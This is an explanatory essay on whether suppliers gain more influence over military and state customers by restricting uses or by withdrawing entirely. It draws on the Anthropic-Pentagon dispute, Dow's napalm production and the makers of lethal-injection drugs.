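# Partial refusal versus full exit: how AI firms can respond to military demands

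## What are partial refusal and full exit, and how can a supplier's influence be measured?

A company that objects to how a government or its armed forces use its products has broadly two options. In a partial refusal, it keeps serving the customer but forbids certain uses of its product or declines certain projects. In a full exit, it stops serving the customer altogether or stops making the product.

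For firms that develop artificial intelligence (AI), the choice between partial refusal and full exit became a public issue in 2018, when Google employees protested against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage. It returned with much more at stake in 2026, when the US government cut off Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, over limits the firm had placed on military use. Suppliers in other industries had faced similar demands long before. Chemical companies made napalm, an incendiary weapon, for the Vietnam War. Drug makers found prisons using their anaesthetics in executions, and technology firms sold surveillance equipment to governments that used it against their critics. These disputes help show which strategy leaves a supplier more influence, meaning more effect on what the customer does, on the contract terms that it or its rivals later obtain, or on the law.

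### Refusing a use, leaving, or setting no limits

Anthropic's position in early 2026 was a partial refusal. The firm wanted to keep supplying the Pentagon but, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), would not let its products be used for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. It argued that AI was not yet reliable enough for such weapons and that domestic surveillance violated fundamental rights. Such limits are use restrictions, meaning contract terms or technical measures that forbid a named use of a product the customer may otherwise use.

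The American drug company Hospira chose full exit in 2011. It stopped making sodium thiopental, an anaesthetic that US states used in lethal injections, which ended the supply to hospitals as well as prisons.

A supplier can also serve the customer and set no limits of its own. Military contracts do this with an "any lawful use" clause, which lets the government use a product for any legal purpose. Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026) reported that Elon Musk's company xAI agreed to such terms for its model Grok in February 2026. There is a military case for this option as well as a commercial one. In September 2026 a federal appeals court in Washington, by two votes to one, took seriously Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's concern that overly constrained models might shut down unexpectedly and cause important military operations to fail.

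Whether a refusal is partial or full depends on whether one considers the project, the customer, the product or the whole national market. A full exit at one of these scales is a partial refusal at the next one up. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) recounts that Google announced in June 2018 that it would let its drone-footage contract, Project Maven, lapse in 2019. Google left that project entirely, but said it would go on working with the military in other areas. Hospira gave up one drug and went on making many others. The Ethical Trading Initiative, an alliance of companies, trade unions and charities, also recognizes both kinds of withdrawal, defining responsible disengagement as withdrawing "partially or fully" from a relationship or a place. The terms stay usable if they refer to the customer or the product in dispute, so that Google's departure from Maven counts as partial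 refusal and Hospira's decision as full exit.

The line between setting no limits and setting some can also be unclear. On February 27, 2026, OpenAI agreed to put its models on the Pentagon's classified network, which is used for secret work. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement reflected the firm's principles against domestic mass surveillance and for human responsibility in the use of force, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026). Such wording may restrict the Pentagon more than the law does, or it may only restate the law, and outsiders cannot tell which from Altman's summary.

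A supplier does not always get to choose between partial refusal and full exit. Anthropic tried to stay on restricted terms, and the government gave it until 5:01 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful use". When the firm refused, the president ordered federal agencies to stop using its systems, as *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes. Hegseth also designated the firm a supply-chain risk, a formal finding that a supplier's products endanger national security systems, which bars those products from certain contracts. The customer had turned a partial refusal into something close to a full exit. Courts have since divided over the designation. The Washington court upheld it under one law, a month after a federal judge in San Francisco struck down a parallel designation under another. A contract can also rule out refusal in advance. The cloud-computing contract that Google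 and Amazon signed with Israel in 2021 prevents the companies from denying service to particular government bodies or halting it under boycott pressure.

### Exit and voice

The usual terms for these choices come from the economist Albert Hirschman's 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*. Hirschman asked what people do when a firm or organisation they deal with gets worse. Some leave, as when customers buy elsewhere or members resign, which he called exit. Others stay and try to change things by complaining, petitioning or organising, which he called voice. Exit is simple, but a manager who sees sales fall learns only that something is wrong, not what it is. People who use voice can explain the problem, but this takes more effort and they may not be heard.

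Hirschman was mainly interested in how exit and voice affect each other. Voice is stronger when exit is a credible threat, because managers have a reason to listen to complainers who they know can leave. But very easy exit can weaken voice. If leaving has no downside, people leave instead of arguing, and those who care most about quality tend to go first, so the organisation loses the critics who might have improved it. Dissenters who will never leave also lose most of their power, because they are predictable. Hirschman pointed to officials in Lyndon Johnson's administration who doubted the Vietnam War but stayed in their posts and kept voicing their doubts. Their colleagues learned to expect the objections and discount them.

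Hirschman wrote mainly about customers, members and citizens, but his logic applies fairly well to suppliers. Partial refusal is better thought of as a small exit, from one use, than as voice, and it keeps open a channel for voice about everything else. Full exit closes that channel, though the firm can still lobby, testify and sue. Hirschman noted that someone who quits can go on criticising from outside, and may have good reason to if the organisation's conduct still affects him. But a supplier that leaves loses the influence it had because the customer needed its product.

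In *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice*, the political scientist Gehlbach uses game theory to model the relationship between exit and voice. In the model, exit is costly, and an organisation's leaders can prevent it by choosing a suitable policy. Voice is the members' capacity to take part in setting policy. It is also costly, but it wins members a share of what both sides save when nobody leaves.

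Some invented numbers show how a supplier's threat to leave might work. Suppose a disputed use is worth 20 to a defence ministry, and losing the supplier would mean a loss of 100 for the ministry. Allowing the use would mean a loss of 50 for the supplier, in staff who resign, reputation and conscience, while leaving would mean a loss of 30 in business. The threat to leave is then credible, since 30 is less than 50, and the ministry does better to give up the use than to lose the supplier. It need not give up all of it. A compromise that allowed the use in rare cases would keep the supplier if it brought the supplier's loss to just under 30. Whether the supplier gets more than this minimum depends on its voice, meaning its lawyers, its engineers with security clearances, and its access to the people who draft the contract. The supplier would lose its leverage if a rival could take over at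 a loss to the ministry of only 5, because the ministry would rather replace the supplier than give up a use worth 20. It would also lose its leverage if leaving meant a loss of 60, because it would then give way in the end, and a ministry that knew this would concede nothing.

### Leverage under the UN Guiding Principles

Hirschman asked what works, whereas the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011) concern what a company ought to do, and they put its options in order. John Ruggie, the UN secretary-general's special representative on the subject, drew them up, and the UN Human Rights Council endorsed them unanimously in June 2011, as the UN's interpretive guide *The Corporate Responsibility to Respect Human Rights* (2011) notes. They create no new obligations in international law, but they set an expectation that goes beyond compliance with national law.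 A company therefore does not meet its responsibility merely because a use is lawful where it happens.

Under Principle 19, what a firm should do once it has found a harm depends on how it is involved. A company that causes a harm should stop. A company that contributes to one should end its contribution and use its leverage to reduce whatever harm remains. The hardest case is a company that has done neither, but whose product is directly linked to the harm through a business relationship, a term that expressly includes relationships with state bodies. A firm whose general-purpose model is used in a surveillance programme could plausibly be in that position, while one that tailored the model to the programme would look more like a contributor.

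The commentary to Principle 19 sets out what a company should do when it is linked to harm caused by another party. If the company has leverage, meaning it can change that party's wrongful practices, it should use it. If it has none, it should look for ways to gain some, for instance by offering incentives or acting together with other companies. It should consider ending the relationship only if it lacks leverage and cannot gain any, and it should first take into account credible assessments of the harm that leaving might do. The worse the abuse, the sooner the company needs to see change. A company that stays while the abuse continues should be able to show its continuing efforts to reduce it, and should accept the reputational, financial or legal consequences of staying.

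The Principles broadly endorse partial refusal, with full exit as the last resort, but they fit military customers imperfectly. The commentary calls a relationship "crucial" if it provides something essential to the company's business for which no reasonable alternative source exists. That describes a company that buys from an abuser. An AI firm sells to the customer, so its leverage depends on whether the customer has an alternative source. The Principles also do not address how much leverage a company is likely to have over an army. *Business in Conflict-Affected and High-Risk Contexts*, by the responsible-business consultancy BSR, reports that companies typically have little leverage over government actors. If so, many firms would quickly reach the last step, full exit.

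Later UN guidance has not removed the difficulty. OHCHR B-Tech's *Taking action to address human rights risks related to end-use* (2020), from the UN human rights office's project on technology companies, applies the Principles to how customers use technology. It says companies should influence their business partners as well as change their own practices. OHCHR's *Business and Human Rights in Challenging Contexts* (2023) returns to the choice between staying and leaving.

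A company may leave without expecting to change anything. In *Staying or Leaving Myanmar Part 2*, the Institute for Human Rights and Business observed that leaving Myanmar after the military coup might distance a company from future abuses and guilt by association but change nothing on the ground. Things might even get worse if companies less committed to human rights took over. Avoiding complicity is a serious reason to leave, but it is different from having influence, so an exit can achieve one without the other.

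### Five measures of influence

Under Principle 20, companies should track whether their response to a harm is working, using numbers and the accounts of the people affected. For a supplier that has refused something, five measures cover most of what matters.

1. How much of the refused use still happened. The right comparison is with what the customer would have done had the supplier agreed, which nobody observes directly. Executions at least leave a public count. Military use of AI on a classified network leaves none that outsiders can see, and usually none that the supplier can see.

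2. How long replacement took, and what it cost. This captures replaceability: how fast, how cheaply and how fully a customer can get the refused product elsewhere. Until February 2026 Claude was the only AI model available in the military's classified systems, by Axios' account. The Pentagon then expected to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic by October, as reported by Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, about seven months after the president's order. The time alone says little about whether the substitute was as good. The supplier's own losses matter too, because they affect whether the next firm will dare to refuse; Anthropic says that the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business.

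3. What terms the firm or its rivals later obtained. A refusal can fail for the firm that made it and still help the next one, if the customer decides that a few limits are cheaper than another quarrel. It can also teach rivals to ask for nothing. Contract texts are the best evidence here and are often secret, which leaves company announcements, and companies have every reason to describe their own terms generously.

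4. Whether any rule changed. Laws, export controls and procurement rules outlast a single contract and bind firms that never objected to anything. The change can go against the supplier. After the Anthropic dispute, *The End of the Foundation Model Era* reports, federal officials were developing procurement rules that would require AI vendors to grant the government irrevocable rights to every lawful use. If those rules take effect, the dispute will have narrowed the room for every later partial refusal.

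5. What legitimate users lost. Patients may need the drug that prisons want for executions, and a military office that uses a model to summarise documents has no part in a quarrel over autonomous weapons. Full exit will usually score worse on this measure, since it withdraws the product from everyone, though a restriction can also do damage if it is clumsy or if resellers over-apply it.

The measures can give conflicting results, and there is no obvious way to combine them. A firm that cares mostly about the use itself will focus on the first. One that hopes to shape an industry might accept a poor result on that measure in return for a good one on terms or rules.

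The evidence is also limited to perhaps a dozen well-documented cases, which are not a fair sample. Disputes become known when they go badly or when employees protest, so the record probably omits suppliers that quietly got a restriction written into a contract and those that quietly gave way. None of the older products is much like AI. Once sold, a napalm bomb or a vial of anaesthetic works the same whatever its maker later decides. The supplier of a commercial AI model can change what a military is able to do long after the sale, through its policies, its updates or its withdrawal of service. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) treats this dependence as a danger to the state. It could give AI firms more leverage than chemical companies had, but it also gives governments a stronger motive to remove that leverage, by lining up several suppliers or by signing contracts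 that leave the supplier no discretion.

The main difficulty in measuring a supplier's influence is that outcomes have other causes. Executions in a state may fall because courts intervene, juries grow reluctant to impose death sentences or the drugs run out, often all in the same years. An army may stop using a weapon because the war has ended. If a customer changes its conduct around the time a supplier refuses, the refusal deserves credit only to the extent that a specific mechanism connects the two, such as a shortage the customer complained about at the time or a contract term it conceded.

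## What changed when companies stopped making napalm?

Napalm is a jellied fuel that sticks to whatever it hits and can burn through skin to the bone. Scientists at Harvard developed it for the US Army in 1942, and American forces dropped it on Japan and Korea. Dow Chemical made it for the Vietnam War and stopped in 1969, after three years of protest. People often remember this as a company giving up a weapon under public pressure. Its value as an example of full exit depends on whether Dow chose to stop and whether stopping made any difference to the Air Force.

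### How Dow became the only supplier

Napalm was originally made by thickening gasoline with a kind of soap. In 1965 the Air Force introduced napalm B, which used polystyrene, a common plastic, so the Pentagon turned to the plastics industry. Propes writes in *Napalm Burned at City Hall*, a local history from Long Beach, California, that the Pentagon asked all 17 American polystyrene makers to bid and that Dow's was one of the winning bids. The work was not difficult; the Pop History Dig, a history website, describes a small group of workers at Dow's plastics plant in Torrance, California, mixing polystyrene with gasoline and benzene.

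In 1967 Dow's president, Herbert Doan, wrote in *The Dow Diamond*, a company publication, that other companies had made napalm but Dow was now the only producer. He did not name the others or explain why they had stopped. Their reasons matter here because a firm that left on grounds of conscience would be very different evidence from one that lost a later bid.

Protest reached at least one other site. Residents of Redwood City, California, formed a committee to keep a napalm bomb factory out of their town, but they lost in court. HistoryNet traces the national campaign against Dow to that defeat. A lost court case is weak evidence that protest drove the other makers out. If protest did drive some of them out, it concentrated production in the one company that would not stop making napalm.

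### Why Dow stayed, and what it paid for staying

Money does not explain why Dow kept making napalm. Doan put the contract at about $5 million in 1966, less than half of one percent of sales, and expected a smaller share in 1967. TIME's *Dow Drops Napalm* (November 1969) also put napalm at about half of one percent of sales, which by then were $1.6 billion a year. That would be about $8 million, but The Pop History Dig cites an estimate that Dow never made more than $5 million worth in any year. On any of these figures, napalm was a small part of Dow's business. TIME's *Students Ire Against Fire* (1967) reported that about 100 of Dow's 35,000 employees worked on it.

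Doan's reason was that Dow had a duty to produce what American soldiers needed in wartime if it was able to. Critics compared the company to the German industrialists who pleaded at Nuremberg that they had only followed orders. Doan rejected the comparison because the American government still answered to its people, and because Dow had made its own moral judgment of the government's long-range goals and supported them. He said Dow would stop supporting the government if despotic leaders ever took over, and that the company was willing to stand judgment if history proved it wrong.

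Doan thought a supplier should make a moral judgment about the government as a whole and then supply it, without judging each weapon or war separately. He supported this with letters from soldiers, including an infantry captain who credited napalm with saving countless American lives, and a letter from Defense Secretary Robert McNamara denying that US forces used it indiscriminately.

Dow's board debated whether to stop making napalm in 1967 and voted to continue over some dissent, according to a PBS history programme cited in International Business Times' *The Smell Of Napalm On 'Mad Men'*. In May 1968 clergy and students lectured the board on what napalm does to people, but the directors renewed the contract, according to the Global Nonviolent Action Database's *US Students Campaign to Stop Dow Chemical Company From Manufacturing Napalm*.

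The protests began in earnest in May 1966, when pickets at Dow's New York office and the Torrance plant called for a boycott of its products, including Saran Wrap, its plastic kitchen film. They soon spread to campuses. The Pop History Dig counts 133 demonstrations against Dow's recruiters in 1967. At Harvard, 250 students barricaded a Dow laboratory director in a conference room for seven hours. At the University of Wisconsin, police broke up a sit-in with clubs and tear gas, and 47 students and 19 officers went to hospital. By one account, that day led to nearly 2,000 newspaper articles and editorials about Dow and napalm. Dow also had supporters, and when students picketed the Torrance plant in 1966, about 150 counter-protesters turned up to back it.

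Recruiting was a sensible target for protest. Dow planned to visit 330 colleges that school year and hold more than 11,000 interviews, and in one recent year fewer than 2,400 new chemical engineers had been available to hire. But the measurable damage was small. Doan could detect no effect on sales and reported more interviews than the year before. TIME found that Dow was hiring graduates at about the same pace as the previous year, and according to the Global Nonviolent Action Database, Dow reported stable recruitment throughout. Most of these figures came from Dow, which had reason to play down the harm, but nobody seems to have produced figures that contradict them.

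The damage to Dow's reputation was greater. Doan admitted that in some people's minds a firm with more than 800 products was becoming the company that made napalm. In the mid-1980s Dow was still trying to repair its reputation with an advertising campaign that cost more than $50 million, though by then dioxin pollution and the defoliant Agent Orange had also harmed its image.

### The use restriction that Dow never tried

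One group of critics at first asked Dow to restrict its napalm sales rather than stop making napalm. The Medical Committee for Human Rights was an organisation of health workers that had grown up in the civil rights movement. In March 1968, after someone gave it five Dow shares, its chairman, Quentin Young, asked the company to put a resolution to its shareholders that would limit napalm sales to buyers who gave "reasonable assurance" that nobody would use it on or against human beings.

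It is hard to see how the Air Force could have promised to spare human beings. General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, valued napalm because it splashed into foxholes, tunnels and gun pits and reached the men inside better than ordinary bombs did. The promise would have ruled out much of what the military wanted napalm for, so requiring it would probably have had the same effect as leaving the Pentagon contract entirely. A narrower condition, such as a ban on dropping napalm near villages, would have been closer to what the Pentagon said it was already doing, but the Committee did not ask for one. In his 1967 statement, Doan passed on the Pentagon's assurances about civilians without suggesting that Dow write them into the contract.

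Because of company law, the Committee then made a more drastic demand. Dow first replied that the proposal had come too late for the 1968 shareholders' meeting, and in January 1969 refused it outright. Its general counsel argued that the choice of products, customers and conditions of sale was ordinary business for managers to decide. The Committee accepted that managers could decide to whom and under what circumstances Dow sold its products, but insisted that the owners could decide what the company made. Its revised resolution asked for a charter amendment forbidding Dow to make napalm at all. The objectors thus moved from a partial refusal to a full exit for a procedural reason, since a ban on a product, unlike a condition on a sale, looked like a question for owners. The Committee acknowledged that any such amendment would still be subject to the Defense Production Act of 1950, which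 lets the government require firms to accept defence orders and fill them first.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates shareholder votes, let Dow leave the resolution off the ballot, and the Committee went to court. In July 1970 the federal appeals court in Washington sent the matter back to the SEC for a proper explanation. In *Medical Committee for Human Rights v. Securities and Exchange Commission*, Judge Edward Tamm (1970) observed that Dow had called the proposal both a matter of everyday business and a general political cause, and that these two objections together could exclude almost anything. Dow's management had also said repeatedly that it made napalm in spite of business considerations, because it thought this was right. Tamm accepted that managers need freedom in day-to-day business judgments, but saw no reason for the rules to shield their moral and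 political preferences from shareholders. Doan's appeal to principle had therefore made the contract easier for shareholders to challenge.

At its May 1971 meeting, Dow let shareholders vote on the resolution without conceding that it had to, and less than 3 percent of those voting supported it. In January 1972 the Supreme Court, in an opinion by Justice Thurgood Marshall, held that the vote had made the case moot and vacated the appeals court's ruling. Justice William Douglas, the only dissenter, described the proposal as a ban on manufacture, so the shareholders seem never to have voted on the original restriction. The result is also a poor guide to how they would have voted in 1968, because Dow had stopped making napalm about two years before the vote.

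Dow never proposed a restriction to the Pentagon, so the napalm case cannot show how a partial refusal would have fared. The Pentagon might have accepted a mild restriction, ignored it after delivery or taken its order elsewhere.

### Did Dow withdraw, or lose the contract?

Dow's napalm contract expired in May 1969 and the company, in TIME's words, "quietly stopped" production. The news took months to get out. In November, students at Notre Dame locked up a Dow recruiter to protest napalm, which Dow no longer made. Solicitor General Erwin Griswold told the U.S. Supreme Court in *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Medical Committee for Human Rights* (1971) that Dow had stopped making napalm for the government and had no plans to resume.

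Accounts conflict on why Dow stopped making napalm. Propes writes that Dow gave up the contract because of bad publicity. In *Civil Rights and Shareholder Activism*, the law professor Haan (2019) thinks that public controversy and the shareholder campaign almost certainly had some influence, though Dow never conceded any, since Dow stopped around the time of the first annual meeting that could have considered the Committee's proposal. The Global Nonviolent Action Database states that Dow bid for a new contract in June 1969 and lost, and leaves open whether the protests had anything to do with it. The Pop History Dig reports that another company underbid Dow, and that Dow officials said they would bid again in the next round.

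The evidence favors the explanation that Dow lost the bid. The database cites a *New York Times* article from November 1969 headlined "Napalm Bid Lost, Dow Still Target", so this account dates from the time, whereas Propes was writing fifty years later. Haan's argument from timing is also weaker than it looks, because the SEC had told Dow by early April that it could leave the napalm resolution off the ballot, so the company did not face a vote that May. And if Dow had given in to the protesters, it would have had good reason to tell them, since they were still locking up its recruiters.

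On the present evidence, Dow more likely lost the napalm contract than refused it, but the protests may have affected how hard it tried to win. A company that no longer wants a contract can bid high and lose it, without conceding anything to the protesters or seeming to abandon the troops. The prices that Dow and its rival offered would help settle whether Dow did this, but none of these accounts gives them.

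Dow also kept the military as a customer. It was the largest supplier of Agent Orange, providing about a third of the nearly 13 million gallons that US forces sprayed in Vietnam until 1970.

### Napalm after Dow

The Air Force had a new napalm supplier about two months after Dow's contract ran out. *Who Are the Mad Bombers?*, a list of weapons contracts from the radical scientists' group Science for the People, includes a July 11, 1969 award to American Electric of La Mirada, California. The firm was to supply about 4.5 million pounds of napalm, loaded into bomb cases, for $408,265, or roughly nine cents a pound. A second award, worth $9.2 million, followed on October 23 for firebombs filled with napalm. A subsidiary, Diamond Plastics, did the work in Long Beach, near Dow's plant in Torrance.

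Dow had been the only supplier, but it was easy for the Air Force to replace because the mixture was simple and its ingredients were ordinary industrial goods. Dow could have credibly threatened to leave, since leaving would have cost it very little, but the threat would have given it almost no power to bargain for limits.

There is also no sign that the military used less napalm as a result. Times Higher Education's *Napalm*, a review of Robert Neer's history of the weapon, notes that Dow got out but that other companies were ready to take its place. SpeedReaders' *Napalm* describes how a South Vietnamese aircraft dropped napalm off target near the village of Trang Bang in June 1972 and burned nine-year-old Kim Phuc, whose photograph became one of the best-known images of the war. Yearly tonnage would be a better test than one attack, but a two-month gap between contracts could have had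 little effect. Dow's exit therefore did not harm legitimate users, because soldiers could still get napalm and civilian customers could still buy everything else the company made.

Stopping napalm production did not bring Dow much relief. Students kept protesting against its other war work, and people still associated the company with napalm into the 1980s. American Electric, the new supplier, also attracted some protest. Activists planned a picket at its Long Beach plant for December 1969, and one of them, C. T. Weber, took a roasting pan of napalm to the city council, lit it at the lectern and had trouble putting it out. Propes found little other record of the opposition. Production had moved from a company with a famous household brand to one that was probably much harder to shame, and there is no evidence that American Electric asked for any limits.

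The rules did change, but it is hard to credit Dow's exit with that. In American company law, the think tank AIER argues that the 1970 appeals court ruling opened the way to a flood of shareholder proposals on social questions. Haan is less sure, since the Supreme Court vacated the ruling and never returned to the issue. Either way, the change came from the Committee's lawsuit, which it filed while Dow was still fighting the proposal.

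International law took longer to change. In 1980 states agreed on a protocol on incendiary weapons, the third attached to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. It forbids using such weapons against civilians or dropping them from aircraft on military targets among concentrations of civilians. The United States ratified the protocol only in 2009, and reserved the right to use incendiaries against such targets where it judged that they would cause fewer casualties than the alternatives. Armies may still make and own napalm, and use it on enemy troops in the open. The protocol is a narrower use restriction than the one the Medical Committee proposed in 1968, and it binds the armed forces of the states that join it, whoever their supplier is.

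The unannounced lapse of one company's contract eleven years earlier is unlikely to have contributed much to this. In *American Hellfire*, an introduction to an interview with Neer, Lindley gives more weight to the books, poems, songs and films that made napalm seem monstrous after the war. Student protesters had begun to change napalm's image in the 1960s, and Dow's continued production helped them do so more than its exit in 1966 would have.

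## Did drug makers limit executions more by restricting sales or by leaving the market?

Dow never tried a use restriction, but the makers of execution drugs tried both exit and restriction within six months. In January 2011 Hospira stopped making sodium thiopental, and many states switched to pentobarbital, a similar sedative. In July pentobarbital's Danish maker, Lundbeck, set out to keep the drug from prisons while still selling it to hospitals. Because the customers and the disputed use were the same, the two cases allow an unusually close comparison of full exit and partial refusal. The comparison is imperfect because the states were still adjusting to Hospira's exit when Lundbeck acted.

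Most states at the time gave prisoners three injections: an anaesthetic, a drug that paralyses the muscles, and potassium chloride to stop the heart. Without a working anaesthetic, the other two drugs would cause suffocation and severe pain, so a state that lost its anaesthetic had to find another or stop executions.

### Why Hospira left

Hospira's thiopental shortage began before anyone asked it to refuse a sale. Outsourcing-Pharma's *Hospira kills production of death-row drug, Pentothal* (2011) traces the shortage to 2009, when the firm's raw-material suppliers had manufacturing problems. Hospira had no American plant that could make the drug, so it planned to restart production at Liscate, in Italy. The Italian parliament would allow this only if the company ensured nobody used the drug in executions. In a statement reported by DrBicuspid's *Politics prompt permanent end to U.S. Pentothal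 production* (2011), Hospira said Italy wanted it to control the product "all the way to the ultimate end user".

Hospira left the thiopental market on January 21, 2011. It said it could not stop others from diverting the drug to prisons, and according to Death Penalty News (2011) it did not want to risk liability in Italy. Correctional News' *Hospira Scraps Lethal Injection Drug* (2011) reported that 34 of the 35 states with lethal injection used the drug and that no other American company made it.

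Hands Off Cain, the Italian group that had pressed for the guarantee, said in *Excellent Decision by Hospira to Cease Production of Sodium Thiopental* (2011) that it would have settled for a medical-use clause in Hospira's sales contracts and an effort to keep Italian thiopental out of prisons. Hospira might therefore have stayed in the market on terms its critics could accept. But the campaigners could not protect it from Italian law, and a contract clause is much weaker than controlling the drug down to the last user. Hospira also had little reason to take the risk for an old drug that hospitals had largely replaced.

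Some patients still needed thiopental. The American Society of Anesthesiologists called it a first-line anaesthetic in many cases, and AORN's *Anesthesiologists "Extremely Troubled" by Sodium Thiopental Shortage* reports the society's warning that Hospira's decision could put surgical patients at risk. Nobody seems to have counted the patients who did worse on a substitute. The number may be small, since propofol and other newer drugs had already overtaken thiopental and hospitals had been coping with shortages for more than a year.

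Prisons adapted quickly. During the 2010 shortage, Arizona and California looked for foreign suppliers and Oklahoma switched to pentobarbital; Ohio announced the same switch the week Hospira left the market (Death Penalty Information Center, 2011). By July 1, 2011, states had used pentobarbital in 15 executions.

Switching from thiopental to pentobarbital raised states' drug costs, but the sums were still trivial for a state government. According to Pharmaceutical Processing World, Ohio paid $218 for five grams of thiopental and later $2,158 for the same amount of pentobarbital. Texas spent about as much on pentobarbital for one execution in May 2011 as it had spent on thiopental for 17 executions in 2010.

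### How Lundbeck moved from letters to controls

Lundbeck first wrote to prisons in 11 states demanding that they stop using pentobarbital. None had replied by May 2011, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *Sole Provider of New Drug for U.S. Executions Faces Ethical Dilemma*. More states were planning to adopt the drug. The letters objected that executions fell "outside its approved indications", but this gave prisons no legal reason to stop, because American law generally lets doctors use an approved drug for other purposes. Lundbeck also didn't threaten any consequences. It was the only company selling injectable pentobarbital in the United States, but it had never sold directly to prisons. They bought the drug from distributors, who kept supplying them.

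Reprieve, a London-based human rights group, and Amnesty International urged Lundbeck to go further and make sure that its product did not reach execution chambers. Lundbeck replied that halting supply would hurt people with severe epilepsy, for whom pentobarbital is an emergency treatment. It also argued that its Danish headquarters could not control distribution because a plant in the United States made the drug. Buhmann (2012), in *Damned if You Do, Damned if You Don't*, analyses the dispute under the UN Guiding Principles as a conflict between the company's human rights responsibilities to prisoners and to patients.

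The argument about patients was the stronger one. PharmaTimes' *Lundbeck moves to stop use of Nembutal for executions in USA* reports a survey, cited by Lundbeck, in which 90 percent of more than 200 American doctors and pharmacists said that losing the Nembutal brand would compromise their options for treating certain emergency seizures. A company survey deserves some caution, but the medical use was real, and Nembutal brought in less than one percent of Lundbeck's sales, so money was probably not the main reason to keep selling it. The argument about headquarters did not last. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Lundbeck U-turn in execution drug row* describes how Lundbeck's chief executive, Ulf Wiinberg, met Reprieve to discuss restrictions three months after the company had dismissed the idea of making distributors sign end-user agreements. Buhmann learned from Amnesty's Danish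 branch that Reprieve had proposed the scheme Lundbeck adopted.

This scheme was a form of restricted distribution, in which a maker approves orders and binds resellers so that its product does not reach a barred user. Lundbeck's press release, reproduced in Hands Off Cain's *Lundbeck overhauls pentobarbital distribution program to restrict misuse* (2011), sets out how it worked:

1. Lundbeck told its distributors in late June that it would supply Nembutal only through a specialty pharmacy "drop ship" programme, a single channel that sends the drug to approved buyers and leaves no stock with ordinary wholesalers.

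2. Each buyer had to sign a form stating that the drug was for its own use, that it would not pass any on without Lundbeck's written permission, and that it would not make the drug available for capital punishment.

3. Lundbeck reviewed every order before clearing it for shipment, and turned down prisons in states that were carrying out executions.

4. Wiinberg said that the company would take action against any distributor that broke the agreement.

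The distributor Cardinal Health, which had supplied the corrections departments of Georgia and Oregon, helped set up the scheme. Bluestein (2011), in *Danes restrict use of death penalty drug*, immediately identified its main weakness, that it did not affect drugs already sold. Texas had enough for the eight executions it had scheduled through September, and Ohio had enough for its next one, but Oklahoma had none. A blog critical of Lundbeck, cited by Buhmann, had counted 36 executions with pentobarbital by mid-November, more than half of them after the company announced its controls. Lundbeck had conceded that it could not make guarantees.

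In December 2011 Lundbeck sold Nembutal to the American drug maker Akorn as part of a package of older products, and Akorn took over the restrictions. Hospira had left no such restrictions for a later maker of thiopental to take over.

### How the restrictions spread

European governments also restricted exports by law. Britain blocked exports of thiopental for executions in November 2010, after a legal challenge from Reprieve. In 2011 its business secretary, Vince Cable, pressed the European Commission to extend the ban across the European Union, according to Pharmaceutical Processing World. That December the EU began to require official permission for exports of thiopental, pentobarbital and related barbiturates, so that authorities could refuse a shipment likely to end in an execution. The rule applied to every exporter, including firms that had never objected. If Hospira had gone ahead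 with making thiopental in Italy, its exports would have faced these controls within a year.

These controls mattered most when a state's choice of execution drug put its hospitals' supply at risk. In 2013 Missouri planned to use propofol, the standard anaesthetic in American surgery. Most of the country's supply came from Europe, much of it from the German company Fresenius Kabi, which refused to sell propofol for executions. Anaesthesiologists warned that an execution might lead the EU to restrict propofol exports, leaving hospitals short, and Governor Jay Nixon dropped the plan. The threat of export restrictions worked because European suppliers were still selling to American hospitals. It spared few prisoners, though, because Missouri switched to pentobarbital from a compounding pharmacy, which mixes drugs to order, and executed ten people in 2014.

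In 2015 Pfizer bought Hospira, as A4ID (2019) notes, and with it a range of drugs that states used in executions. These included midazolam, a sedative, and potassium chloride, both basic hospital supplies. In May 2016 Pfizer put seven products under restricted distribution. Wholesalers had to agree not to resell them to prisons for executions, and government buyers had to certify that they wanted them for patient care. More than twenty companies had already adopted limits of some kind. Hospira could stop selling thiopental with modest harm to medicine, but no responsible company could have withdrawn potassium chloride to prevent its use in a few dozen executions a year. Restricted distribution was therefore the only strategy that could keep working as states switched from one drug to another.

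Distributors also restricted sales. McKesson, one of the largest in the country, stated in its 2016 corporate citizenship report, quoted by Reprieve, that its contracts with some drug makers barred sales for lethal injection. When these contracts failed, companies went to court, with mixed results. In 2017 McKesson accused Arkansas of misleading it into selling the state a paralytic drug. A judge barred the state from using the drug, but the Arkansas Supreme Court lifted the order and the state executed four men in eight days. In 2018, hours before an execution in Nevada, the drug maker Alvogen persuaded a judge to forbid the use of its midazolam, and the state called off the execution. A month later Fresenius Kabi asked federal courts to stop Nebraska's first execution since 1997, but they refused.

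In 2019, without waiting for a lawsuit, Ohio Governor Mike DeWine said that if the state used companies' drugs to execute prisoners, they might stop selling it medicines for thousands of other people in its care. He gave this as his reason for wanting a pause in executions, though he may have had others. Ohio has executed nobody since 2018. The Death Penalty Information Center's *Florida's Outlier Status* (2026) records that the state had six executions scheduled in 2025 and that all six prisoners received reprieves. A company that sells a state hundreds of medicines has leverage even if it never threatens to withhold them.

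### How the states got around the limits

States first used up their stocks and looked abroad. Arizona and Georgia bought thiopental from Dream Pharma, a one-man business that operated from an office in a London driving school, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Dealing with medicines misuse in execution by lethal injection*. Nebraska obtained thiopental that the Swiss company Naari had made in India and that a middleman was supposed to send to Africa for medical use. Naari demanded it back. Federal drug agents took illegally imported thiopental from Georgia, Kentucky and Tennessee, and in 2015 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) seized a shipment from India to Texas, according to The Austin Chronicle's *Texas’ Secret Supplier of Execution Drugs Is Accused of Enabling Drug Dealing* (2024). In 2019 the Justice Department concluded that the FDA had no authority over drugs intended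 for executions, which weakened federal control over these imports.

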